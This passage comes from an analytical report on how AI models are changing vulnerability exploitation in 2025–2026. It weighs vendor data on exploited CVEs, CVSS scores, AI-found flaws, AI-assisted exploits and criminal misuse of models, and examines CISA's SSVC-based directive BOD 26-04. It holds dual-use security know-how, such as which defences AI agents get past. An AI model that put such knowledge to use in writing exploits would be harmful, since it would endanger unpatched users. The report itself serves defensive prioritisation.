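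Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. The gap was larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. Actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open models through other providers.

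Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet released them in an update, so users had no patch to install, however they ranked their vulnerabilities.

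## Exploitation observed in 2025 and 2026

By autumn 2026, anyone could download AI models whose cybersecurity abilities were about half a year behind those of the best models. If attackers were using such models to exploit vulnerabilities that used to be too much trouble, records of attacks should begin to show it. Security companies collect most of these records and sell products based on them. Most of these companies found that attackers exploited more vulnerabilities in 2026 than before, but their totals differ several-fold, and few report CVSS scores.

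### Google's count

The fullest study is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Google learns of attacks partly by investigating break-ins, and it sells threat intelligence. Its analysts counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, but that was 141 vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

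*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the average number of vulnerabilities exploited each month rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days must have risen from two or three to about seven. Without August, which had 22 zero-days, the 2026 zero-day average would be between nine and ten, only slightly higher than in 2025. The growth in n-days fits the analysts' suggestion that language models may be helping attackers study patches.

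The number of exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates High Risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Exploited vulnerabilities with any other rating stayed at 8.25 a month, with 99 in 2025 and 66 in the same eight months of 2026, so all of the growth was among those rated High Risk.

### What the High Risk figures mean for CVSS

These ratings are Google's own, not CVSS scores. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, told Greig that a High Risk vulnerability has a notable, direct impact and doesn't require overcoming major mitigating factors. Exploitation should also be reliable and possible on a wide scale. The CVSS Base score doesn't account for scale.

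Google rated about 97% of the 2026 vulnerabilities Low or Medium, whereas more than half of all vulnerabilities score 7.0 or higher under CVSS. A rise in exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates High Risk therefore doesn't show whether the CVSS scores of exploited vulnerabilities have risen or fallen.

It does provide some indirect evidence about how attackers treat difficulty. If easier exploit writing had made them indifferent to obstacles, they should also be exploiting more vulnerabilities with major mitigating factors. That rate held steady at 8.25 a month, which suggests that they mostly exploited more of the vulnerabilities that were already easy targets. This fits the economic argument that attackers with plenty of easy targets have little reason to bother with hard ones. However, Google's analysts may have stopped treating some obstacles as major once agents could deal with them,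 which would move those vulnerabilities into the High Risk group.

A rating that considers reliability and scale may work much better than a severity threshold. High Risk vulnerabilities made up 53% of those exploited in 2026 but at most about 3% of all those disclosed, so choosing them would have been roughly 18 times as good as choosing at random. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher was only 1.4 times as good as choosing at random in the older data. Part of the gap may be due to hindsight, if Google's analysts raise ratings after they see attacks.

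### Vulnerabilities that AI found

Google's analysts also compared vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered with the rest. Half of the first group allowed remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run programs on the victim's machine from elsewhere. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the other figures:

| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
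|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Rated Low Risk | 39% | 69% |
| Rated Medium Risk | 58% | 28% |
| Rated higher (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

Google attributes the gap largely to research programmes directing their agents at infrastructure and at sensitive boundaries between users' privileges. People who audited the same software might also have found serious flaws. The comparison also omits many AI discoveries, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud providers often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE identifier.

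The title of Markovic's article seems too strong given the last row of the table. AI-found vulnerabilities were more often Medium instead of Low, but they were no more likely than others to be in the categories above Medium, and all the growth in exploitation was in the High Risk group. Google itself regards the exploitation of AI-found vulnerabilities as an early indicator, not an established trend.

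In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Patrick Garrity examined whether attackers prefer vulnerabilities found with AI. He checked 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery against the company's list of exploited ones and found 14 matches, or 1.3%. He compares this with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 1.4% divides every vulnerability newly found to be exploited, however old, by the number newly published. A better baseline may be the 1% of 2025's vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited by the end of that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). At that rate, about 11 of the 1,061 would be on the list, so 14 is unremarkable.

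Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Garrity traced 126 published vulnerabilities to the project and found that only one had been exploited. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, most of which hadn't become CVE entries. Garrity concludes that AI discovery of vulnerabilities has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. VulnCheck sells information about exploitation, so it benefits when customers believe that vulnerability counts are a poor guide to danger. But a wish to make AI look frightening can't explain its low count of exploited vulnerabilities.

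### BeyondTrust: found with AI, then attacked within days

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control computers remotely. A flaw in it, CVE-2026-1731, let a stranger run commands on the server without an account. Hacktron, the security company that found the flaw, gives its CVSS score as 9.9. Google's analysts say that Hacktron's AI agent discovered it autonomously. Hacktron credits two of its researchers by name, and The Stack's *Exploitation of critical BeyondTrust bug now underway* reports that one of them, Harsh Jaiswal, said AI had supplied the proof of concept. How much of the work the agent did is unclear.

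Hacktron and BeyondTrust disclosed the vulnerability on 6 February 2026, when about 11,000 installations were exposed. One group of attackers exploited it within four days, and five more groups followed within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

The attackers moved quickly, but they had help unrelated to AI. The security company Rapid7 (2026) published a full technical analysis on 10 February. Somebody put a working exploit on GitHub the same day, and scanning for vulnerable systems surged within 24 hours, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Urges Immediate BeyondTrust Update to Patch RCE Vulnerability Following Active Exploitation* (2026). The first group may have developed its own exploit, with or without an AI model, but later groups could have copied the public code.

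A team that sorted by CVSS Base score would have put this vulnerability near the top of its list on the first day, four days before the earliest relevant deadline and a week before CISA added it to the KEV catalog.

### The zero-day with an invented score

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believe criminals developed with AI. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale. Google worked with the tool's developers to fix the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

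The analysts inferred the use of AI from the code, which had many explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a CVSS score that the model had made up. They don't think the criminals used Google's own model, Gemini. Google reported high confidence that AI helped find the vulnerability and write the exploit, but CyberScoop reported that the analysts had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the vulnerability.

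Google didn't name the tool, so there is no published score to compare with the invented one. The attacker first needs a valid username and password, which would lower a genuine score. Under CVSS 3.1, needing an ordinary account lowers the score of a network vulnerability that causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability from 9.8 to 8.8, provided that the damage stays within the flawed component's security boundary. Criminals can buy stolen passwords in bulk, so this deduction was already doubtful before AI. The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, where a developer had written an exception based on a wrong assumption about what could be trusted. Google's analysts think that language models are good at spotting such contradictions, which traditional scanning tools tend to miss.

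### PHP: the mass attack that hadn't come

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell. Security researchers had found them during audits with OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the vulnerabilities leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

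By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). CrowdSec, a security company whose customers' machines report attacks to a shared network, recorded attempts to use the exploit from 1,187 internet addresses in five days. It had blocked 17 of those addresses before the CVE entries were published.

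The profit model would predict a large attack, because attackers were clearly interested and the vulnerable software runs on an enormous number of machines. Perhaps the rapid patching and the access limits prevented one, or the exploit was less reliable on real sites than on decoys. Attackers may also have broken into some sites quietly, since a lack of reports in the first week is weak evidence that nothing happened.

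### How long attackers take

Vendors often cite the time from disclosure to attack as proof that AI has changed exploitation, but their figures are far apart:

| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to KEV listing, for CVSS 7–10 only | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |
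| Zero Day Clock | Mean time from disclosure to first detected attack | 21.5 days (2025) | −8 hours (July 2026) |

The Rapid7 figures come from Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), and the Zero Day Clock figures come from IT Brief New Zealand (2026). All three measures fell, which is some evidence that attackers got faster. But VulnCheck's latest figure is 80 days and Zero Day Clock's is negative. Zero Day Clock also classifies more than 80% of exploited vulnerabilities as zero-days, while VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation on or before the publication date for only 23%.

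The figures differ partly because a mean is very sensitive to extreme cases. If attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities ten days after disclosure and a tenth 200 days before disclosure, the mean is −11 days, although nine of the ten are n-days. The sets of vulnerabilities also differ. VulnCheck adds a vulnerability whenever evidence of exploitation first appears, even if the flaw is ten years old. An average restricted to vulnerabilities published in 2026 leaves out those that will first be exploited in 2027 or later, so exploitation in the most recent year looks faster than it will once the records are complete.

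VulnCheck's breakdown by age is more useful than its median. Converted to monthly averages, it looks like this:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, per month | First half of 2026, per month |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| More than a year after | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Total | 73.7 | 82.5 |

The number of vulnerabilities exploited between one and 31 days after publication nearly doubled, while the number exploited by the day of publication fell slightly. This fits Google's finding that n-days grew more than zero-days, and would be expected if attackers had become quicker at turning patches into exploits. VulnCheck is more cautious. When it groups vulnerabilities by publication date, about 200 reached its list within 31 days in the first half of 2026, much the same as in earlier periods.

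Faster exploitation matters more when owners patch slowly. Verizon, which sells security services, analysed more than 22,000 breaches for its 2026 report. Exploited vulnerabilities were the entry point for 31% of them, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a vulnerability, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, down from 38%.

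Verizon says in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. But the breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the strongest models existed, and Verizon attributes slower patching to the growing number of vulnerabilities. Exploitation seems to have become the top entry point more because defenders were overloaded than because of AI agents.

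### Which vulnerabilities attackers chose

Attackers mostly kept to familiar targets. Google found that 14% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2026 were in edge and security appliances, such as firewalls, which sit where a company's network meets the internet. VulnCheck also found that attackers still heavily targeted these appliances. But content management systems, the software behind many websites, made up a third of its list of exploited vulnerabilities, a larger share than in the past. Many of those vulnerabilities were in WordPress plugins.

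The shift towards WordPress plugins may simply reflect that more people are now looking at them, though it also loosely fits Carlini and colleagues' prediction that agents would make small, obscure programs worth attacking. VulnCheck links the growth in exploited vulnerabilities since 2024 to three companies, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began assigning CVE identifiers to WordPress plugins in large numbers. Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have been exploiting such plugins for years without anyone recording it.

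Other vendors find less growth than Google does. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) counted 8,539 new vulnerabilities with CVSS scores of 7.0 or higher in the second quarter of 2026, double the 4,268 of a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40. A team that fixed everything from 7.0 up would have had twice as much work for about the same benefit, and its efficiency would have fallen from roughly 0.9% to 0.5%. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published vulnerabilities also fell, from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because the number published grew much faster than the number exploited. The exploited share can fall without any change in the attackers, so a falling share isn't evidence that they have become less dangerous.

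### Log4Shell's 10 and 3

CVSS Base scores don't change as attackers lose interest. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) illustrates this with Log4Shell, whose CVSS score is 10. In October 2026, Log4Shell scored 3 out of 10 on CrowdSec's scale of current activity, and the BeyondTrust vulnerability scored 9.

CrowdSec calculates its scores from more than 60 million attack reports a day, sent by over 300,000 installations of its software. One component measures whether attackers choose their victims or scan the whole internet at random, and another measures whether activity is growing compared with the vulnerability's own history. Scans for Log4Shell are still common, but CrowdSec thinks that most of the people now running them are researchers, testers and latecomers.

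The two vulnerabilities have almost the same CVSS score, 10 and 9.9, so CVSS would not help a team with time for only one decide which to fix first. This illustrates the claim that severity was never a measure of risk. It is little evidence that AI has made things worse, since interest in any vulnerability fades as people patch it, whether people or AI write the exploits. When Log4Shell was new, in December 2021, its score of 10 was a good guide to what attackers were about to do.

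A low activity score doesn't make an unpatched server safe, because a single attacker can still use Log4Shell to take complete control of it. CrowdSec sells access to its tracker and lists of addresses to block, so it has a financial interest in recommending live data. It acknowledges that there is too little data on the day a vulnerability appears, and advises using CVSS and the vendor's advisory until there is more.

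### What attack records miss

Usually nobody can tell whether an attacker used AI. A victim's logs record the commands that arrived, and a well-made exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The criminals in May revealed their use of AI through an invented score and too many comments, which anyone could delete in a minute. Cases like theirs are therefore a biased sample, because they include only attackers careless enough to leave traces.

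The companies that run the models can see more of how attackers use them. Google's analysts watched APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check whether exploits for them worked. This is close to what the economic models predict, that attackers will build up a stock of exploits once each one is cheap to produce. But a provider sees only its own customers, and attackers who download an open-weight model leave no record with any provider.

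Verizon's report includes a broader sample of 793 people and groups that Anthropic penalised for misusing Claude. The median one sought help with 15 documented attack techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Credential Theft as Top Breach Vector* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted malware used well-known methods, with a median of 55 existing programs already doing the same thing. Attackers apparently used AI to do ordinary things faster, which would increase the number of attacks but not necessarily change which vulnerabilities they choose.

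Sensors have a different weakness, which is that they miss attackers who choose their victims instead of scanning everything. VulnCheck's decoy machines saw exploitation of only 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on its list for the first half of 2026. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) named 73 vulnerabilities that deserved priority that month, and only three of them were found solely through decoys. CrowdSec's figures show that attack volume can be misleading. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used network appliance, five days before the fix, but only 24 addresses had tried it on CrowdSec's network since, compared with 1,187 for PHP2Shell. If agents make it easier to tailor an attack to each victim, exploitation could rise while the sensor counts stay flat.

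Each company also defines exploitation differently. For 2025, Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities and VulnCheck counted 884, while the KEV catalog gained 245 entries. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day counts are incomplete and may change as past attacks are discovered. Trends within one company's data are more reliable than comparisons between companies, but even those trends can shift when the company hires more analysts or adds a new source.

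### Has the CVSS profile of exploited vulnerabilities changed?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the CVSS scores of exploited vulnerabilities before and after agents became capable, which would be the most direct evidence on whether AI has made CVSS a worse guide. Google used its own ratings instead of CVSS. Rapid7 found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 7 or higher rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, but it left out lower-scored ones, so its figures can't show whether attackers moved toward them. *KEVology*, by Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, compares the catalog's entries with CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, but it is a guide to using the catalog and doesn't study change over time.

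In the first quarter of 2026, vulnerabilities with a score of 9.0 or higher made up 9.8% of new CVE entries and 32.4% of KEV additions (23 of 71), according to the *Q1 2026 Vulnerability Trends Report* (2026) by AhnLab, a South Korean security company. Their share of KEV additions was 3.3 times what chance would give. The ratio was 3.0 in Empirical Security's older figures for scores of 9.8 or higher. These figures are partial and the comparison is rough, but they show no sign of an effect of AI up to March 2026 at the top of the scale, where one should be easiest to see.

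Hive Pro, which sells vulnerability management software, counted 256 exploited vulnerabilities in its *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2025*. The report cites the 32 rated Medium or Low as proof that severity is an unreliable guide, but the other 224 (87.5%) were rated High or Critical. Jacobs and colleagues found that 82% were in 2022. The two figures come from different kinds of record, so the difference isn't evidence of an improvement, but they don't support the idea that attackers have moved towards vulnerabilities with low scores.

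Rapid7 reported that 62% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 were rated under CVSS as requiring no user interaction, up from 53% a year earlier. That share should have fallen if convincing AI-written messages were making attacks that depend on a victim's click more attractive. However, each quarter had only about 40 exploited vulnerabilities, so the nine-point difference could easily be chance.

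The data for a proper comparison exist. Aviatrix (2026), a cloud security company, has matched all 1,612 vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog up to 5 June 2026 with their NVD records, which include CVSS metrics where analysts have entered them. The relevant metric is Attack Complexity. If 10% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 had High complexity, a researcher with samples the size of VulnCheck's (884 and 495) would probably detect a rise to 15%. With samples the size of Google's (127 and 141), the share would have to reach about 22%.

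The researcher would need to compare these shares with those among all published vulnerabilities, because AI tools may be finding more flaws of one kind than the other. The researcher would also need to use the original scores, because analysts revise entries. Such revisions led Epoch AI (2026) to raise its count of High and Critical vulnerabilities for the record month before Mythos Preview from about 440 to 490. Since April 2026, many vulnerabilities have had only the vendor's score, and version 4.0 no longer counts race conditions under Attack Complexity.

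Even a careful study would be premature. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and equally capable open-weight models may not have arrived until late in the year, if at all. About 30% of the vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's 2026 list had been public for more than a year before anyone reported exploitation. For vulnerabilities published since April, many of these late reports won't exist until the second half of 2027.

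## Rules that replace the score: SSVC, "Automatable" and the US federal directive

On 10 June 2026, CISA told US federal agencies to set patching deadlines using four yes-or-no questions, none of which uses a CVSS score. One is whether attackers can automate exploitation, and AI agents could change that answer more than any of the others. CISA took this question from SSVC, a decision tree that gives an instruction instead of a number.

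### How the tree works

SSVC dates from 2019, and its developers included Jonathan Spring, who had objected to the CVSS formula the year before. The tree that CISA (2022) published for governments and operators of critical infrastructure has four questions:

- Exploitation: is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or reliable evidence of attacks?
- Automatable: could an attacker reliably automate the attack?
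- Technical Impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable software?
- Mission and Well-being: are the stakes for essential services and for people low, medium or high?

Technical Impact is broader than its CVSS counterpart. CVSS counts a leaked administrator's password only as a loss of confidentiality, but CISA treats it as total control if an attacker could use it to take over the software.

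The answers lead to one of four outcomes. Track and Track* mean patching on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. Attend means patching sooner than that, and Act means patching as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, the outcomes are:

| Automatable | Control gained | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
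|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

Once attacks have begun, changing Automatable from "no" to "yes" makes the outcome in CISA's tree more urgent in five of six cases. Without evidence of attacks, the same change makes it more urgent in only three of 12 cases, all with high stakes. Automatable therefore has the most influence when defenders least need to predict attacks.

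### What counts as automatable

SSVC divides an attack into four steps: reconnaissance (finding vulnerable targets), weaponization (preparing the exploit), delivery (getting it to the target) and exploitation (running it). A vulnerability counts as "Automatable" only if an attacker can reliably automate all four.

CISA gives an example of a barrier to automation at each step of an attack. Attackers may be unable to search for the vulnerable component on a network. Preparing the attack may require "human direction for each target". Common firewall settings may block delivery, or a default protection such as address space randomisation may stop the exploit. If an attacker can run code or commands without an account, the answer for "Automatable" is probably "yes".

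CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* asks analysts for a plausible sketch of each step of the attack, such as convincing pseudocode, that takes widely used defences into account. They don't have to build the attack.

AI agents weaken some of these barriers more than others. An agent can replace the person who directs the attack on each target. Mythos Preview repeatedly got past address randomisation in the Linux kernel, sometimes by using a second vulnerability, and CISA lets analysts take such combinations into account. An agent helps an attacker much less when the vulnerable component cannot be found over the network or a firewall blocks access to it.

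The Automatable rating also depends on what "reliably" means. If an attack works one time in six but takes few resources to repeat, an analyst could reasonably answer yes or no. CISA's definition of Automatable doesn't address repeated attempts, although its definition of Technical Impact does. Under Technical Impact, a small chance of total control counts as partial if the attacker can't reasonably try often enough.

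The answers can also go out of date. EPSS's developers retrain their model on new attacks, but a published Automatable answer changes only when an analyst reconsiders it, so a "no" from 2024 may reflect only what attackers could automate then.

CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes a measure that would hold up better than Automatable alone. It combines Automatable with value density (whether each target holds few resources or many) to judge how useful an exploit is to an attacker. This is close to the economic argument that value and reach decide what attackers choose once attacks are cheap. CISA left value density out of both its decision tree and the new directive.

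### The directive of June 2026

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 replaces two earlier directives. Directive 19-02, from 2019, based its deadlines on CVSS severity, giving agencies 15 days to fix Critical vulnerabilities on internet-accessible systems and 30 days to fix High ones. In 2021, CISA introduced the KEV catalog with Directive 22-01 and told agencies to fix everything in it by set dates. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing the dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

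Under the new directive, an agency asks whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploitation, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The agency answers the first question itself, and CISA publishes answers to the other three. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations:

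| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

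"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. In a forensic check, the agency looks for signs that attackers have already broken in. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that CISA's guidance recommends starting the check within two hours of the KEV listing and finishing a report within 72 hours.

CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines, so there is no record yet of how well they work. The deadlines apply to civilian executive branch agencies but not to national security systems.

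CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains the change partly by saying that attackers' "use of AI may further narrow the time defenders have to react". This argument is about speed, and CISA doesn't claim in the directive that CVSS ranks vulnerabilities less accurately than it used to. The directive is therefore weak evidence that AI has made the score worse. According to AFCEA, a CISA official listed emerging AI capabilities among several influences on the directive, along with 11 years of experience with earlier directives.

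Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, point out two changes from SSVC. CISA replaced the three-way question about exploitation with the KEV question, so a public demonstration, which predicted attacks well in older data, no longer counts directly. CISA also dropped the question about mission and well-being, so a server that holds medical records and one that holds a canteen menu get the same deadline if the other answers match.

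### Two vulnerabilities under the old and new rules

Suppose an agency has two unpatched systems. One is a database server on an internal network with a vulnerability that gives complete control to anyone who can reach it. The other is a public web portal with a vulnerability that lets strangers read and alter a little data. Criminals are already exploiting the portal's vulnerability, and CISA has added it to the catalog.

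| | Database server | Web portal |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Publicly exposed | No | Yes |
| In the KEV catalog | No | Yes |
| Automatable | Yes | Yes |
| Control gained | Total | Partial |
| "Fix everything from 7.0 up" | Fix | Leave |
| Directives of 2019 and 2021 | No deadline | Date set in the catalog |
| Directive 26-04 | 60 days | 3 days |

The new directive reverses the order the scores would give, but the older directives had already put the portal first, because one covered only internet-accessible systems and the other only vulnerabilities in the catalog. The database server gets a federal deadline for the first time. Following the new directive would be a much larger change for a company that fixes everything scored 7.0 or higher, since that company would otherwise not fix the portal.

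Changing one answer can greatly change the deadline. If somebody connects the database server to the internet, its deadline drops from 60 days to three. The agency can restore the 60 days by disconnecting it. If an analyst decides that memory protections prevent automation, the server can wait for the next upgrade, which may be years away, even though its score is still 9.8.

### If nearly every answer becomes "yes"

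The directive would lose much of its ability to separate vulnerabilities if agents could automate almost any attack. Imagine an agency with 1,000 vulnerabilities, none of them in the KEV catalog. A hundred are on exposed systems, and half give total control. The table compares its workload if one in five is automatable, spread evenly, with its workload if all of them are:

| Deadline | One in five automatable | All automatable |
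|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 | 50 |
| 14 days | 50 | 50 |
| 60 days | 220 | 900 |
| Next upgrade | 720 | 0 |

The deadline would then depend mainly on exposure. Every vulnerability on an internal system would get 60 days, and every one on an exposed system would get 14 days or three, depending on how much control an attacker would gain.

The most urgent list grows fivefold but is still only 5% of the total. The bigger problem is that the agency can no longer postpone any of its vulnerabilities. At the median organisation's pace of 15% a month, it would fix roughly 300 of its 1,000 vulnerabilities in two months, which is enough to cover the 280 due within 60 days in the first case but far too few for the second. CISA wanted to let agencies put off low-risk work, and they would lose that option.

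The extreme case is probably some way off, because agents still fail often against standard defences and a "yes" requires reliability at every step. A smaller shift would still matter, because a "yes" shortens the deadline in six of the eight pairs of combinations that differ only in Automatable.

Exposure should remain a more reliable criterion, since AI doesn't change which machines connect to the internet. But an attacker who has already broken in can reach internal systems too. Verma and Hindman describe an IBM web server vulnerability scored 9.8 and a Windows vulnerability scored 7.2 that together could take an attacker from the internet to control of a whole network. Neither is in the KEV catalog, and Verma and Hindman say the directive would defer both.

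That seems wrong for the first vulnerability. The directive gives agencies at most 14 days to fix an exposed vulnerability that gives total control, so an agency that meets its deadline breaks the chain. The fix for the second could still wait until the next upgrade if CISA judged that attackers couldn't automate it, and anyone who got in some other way could then use it.

The KEV question has a different weakness, because the catalog lags behind attacks. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, says that evidence of exploitation often appears days, months or years before the listing. VulnCheck sells earlier evidence, so it has an interest in this claim, but the delay is real. The delay matters most for internal systems, where a listing can shorten the deadline from "next upgrade" to 14 days.

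For the worst exposed vulnerabilities the delay matters less, because the directive's deadlines don't depend on an attack. CISA would probably have rated the BeyondTrust flaw automatable with total control, since attackers needed no account. If the directive had been in force and its deadline had been counted from disclosure, agencies with exposed installations would have had to patch by 9 February 2026, about four days before CISA listed the flaw. Attackers were exploiting it by 10 February.

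### Missing and inconsistent answers

In its directive, CISA says it publishes answers for every CVE. On the day the directive came out, Garrity found that only 45.8% of CVEs had them. CISA began publishing the answers in 2024 through its Vulnrichment programme, so much of the gap is probably in older CVEs. According to ISMS.online, the NVD has also carried CISA's answers since June, which makes them easier to find but adds no new ones.

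Agencies have to supply their own answers where CISA hasn't given any. CISA's tree has no "unknown" option, and CERT/CC advises assuming "yes" for Automatable if nothing is known about it. An agency that followed this advice could not wait until the next upgrade to fix any of those vulnerabilities, so missing data would have the same effect as very capable attackers.

VulnCheck calculates the missing answers from CVSS. It marks a vulnerability as automatable if it has Low Attack Complexity, can be exploited over a network without an account or user action, and isn't a memory-corruption flaw. Garrity reports in *Helping Enterprises & Governments Adopt Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* that this rule reproduced 88.9% of CISA's "yes" answers and 92.3% of its "no" answers. A similar rule for Technical Impact, based on the confidentiality and integrity metrics, matched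 95.2% of the "total" answers and 85.6% of the "partial" ones. Hellsten and colleagues also derived both answers from CVSS metrics.

CVSS still largely determines two of the four answers, even though the directive never mentions a score. VulnCheck's rule answers "no" to Automatable when Attack Complexity is High. If AI agents can now overcome the obstacle behind that rating, the "no" is wrong too. In CVSS 3.1, a High rating lowers a score by at most 1.8 points, but under the directive it can change an exposed system's deadline from three days to 14, or an internal system's from 60 days to no fixed date. Excluding memory corruption has the same effect, and Mythos Preview has been good at exploiting that kind of flaw.

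No one seems to know how often two analysts would give the same Automatable answer. When VulnCheck checked cases where its rule disagreed with CISA, it often found inconsistencies in CISA's answers. The company stands to benefit from finding them, but they would be unsurprising in work done by hand on tens of thousands of entries.

Language models did poorly in an early test. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) gave 384 vulnerabilities to four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, and compared the results with CISA's answers. The best F1 scores, which combine coverage and efficiency and have a maximum of 1, were 0.79 for Exploitation and 0.66 for Automatable. When the researchers ran the models' answers through the whole tree, agreement with CISA's outcomes was barely better than chance (kappa of 0.06 to 0.10). Most of the models recommended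 urgent action far too often.

Current models are much stronger, and they could also test some cases by trying the attack. CERT/CC accepts code that demonstrably automates all four steps as grounds for a "yes", and in the *FORGE* tests an exploitation attempt cost about $1.50 per CVE. But neither a success nor a failure would be conclusive, because the results depend heavily on the set-up.

### Scoring the attacker's use of AI

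Automatable doesn't distinguish a simple script from an AI agent. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, propose a scale for the effort of using AI in an attack. For each of the same four steps, the analyst asks up to three questions and gives a score:

- 0 if ready-made AI tools or other automation already exist
- 1 if they don't, but the attacker could train a model on existing data
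- 2 if there are no data, but the attacker could generate them automatically
- 3 if the attacker could do none of these

A vulnerability's overall score is the lowest of its step scores, and a lower score means more danger. Mehra and colleagues try the method on a flaw in a service-desk program's login page that lets an attacker insert database commands (CVE-2025-1156). Finding websites that use the program scores 2, because an attacker could build a crawler to collect training data. Preparing and delivering the attack both score 0, because existing language models can write the necessary web request. They skip the last step because the code runs by itself, so the overall score is 0. The flaw's CVSS version 3.1 score is 7.3, and Mehra and colleagues suggest that analysts could raise its priority.

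Their other example is a flaw in a Juniper network switch that lets a logged-in local user crash part of it (CVE-2024-30384). Finding out who owns such a switch takes individual investigation, which scores 3. They skip the other steps, so the overall score is also 3. They write that an organisation using only this scale could ignore the flaw.

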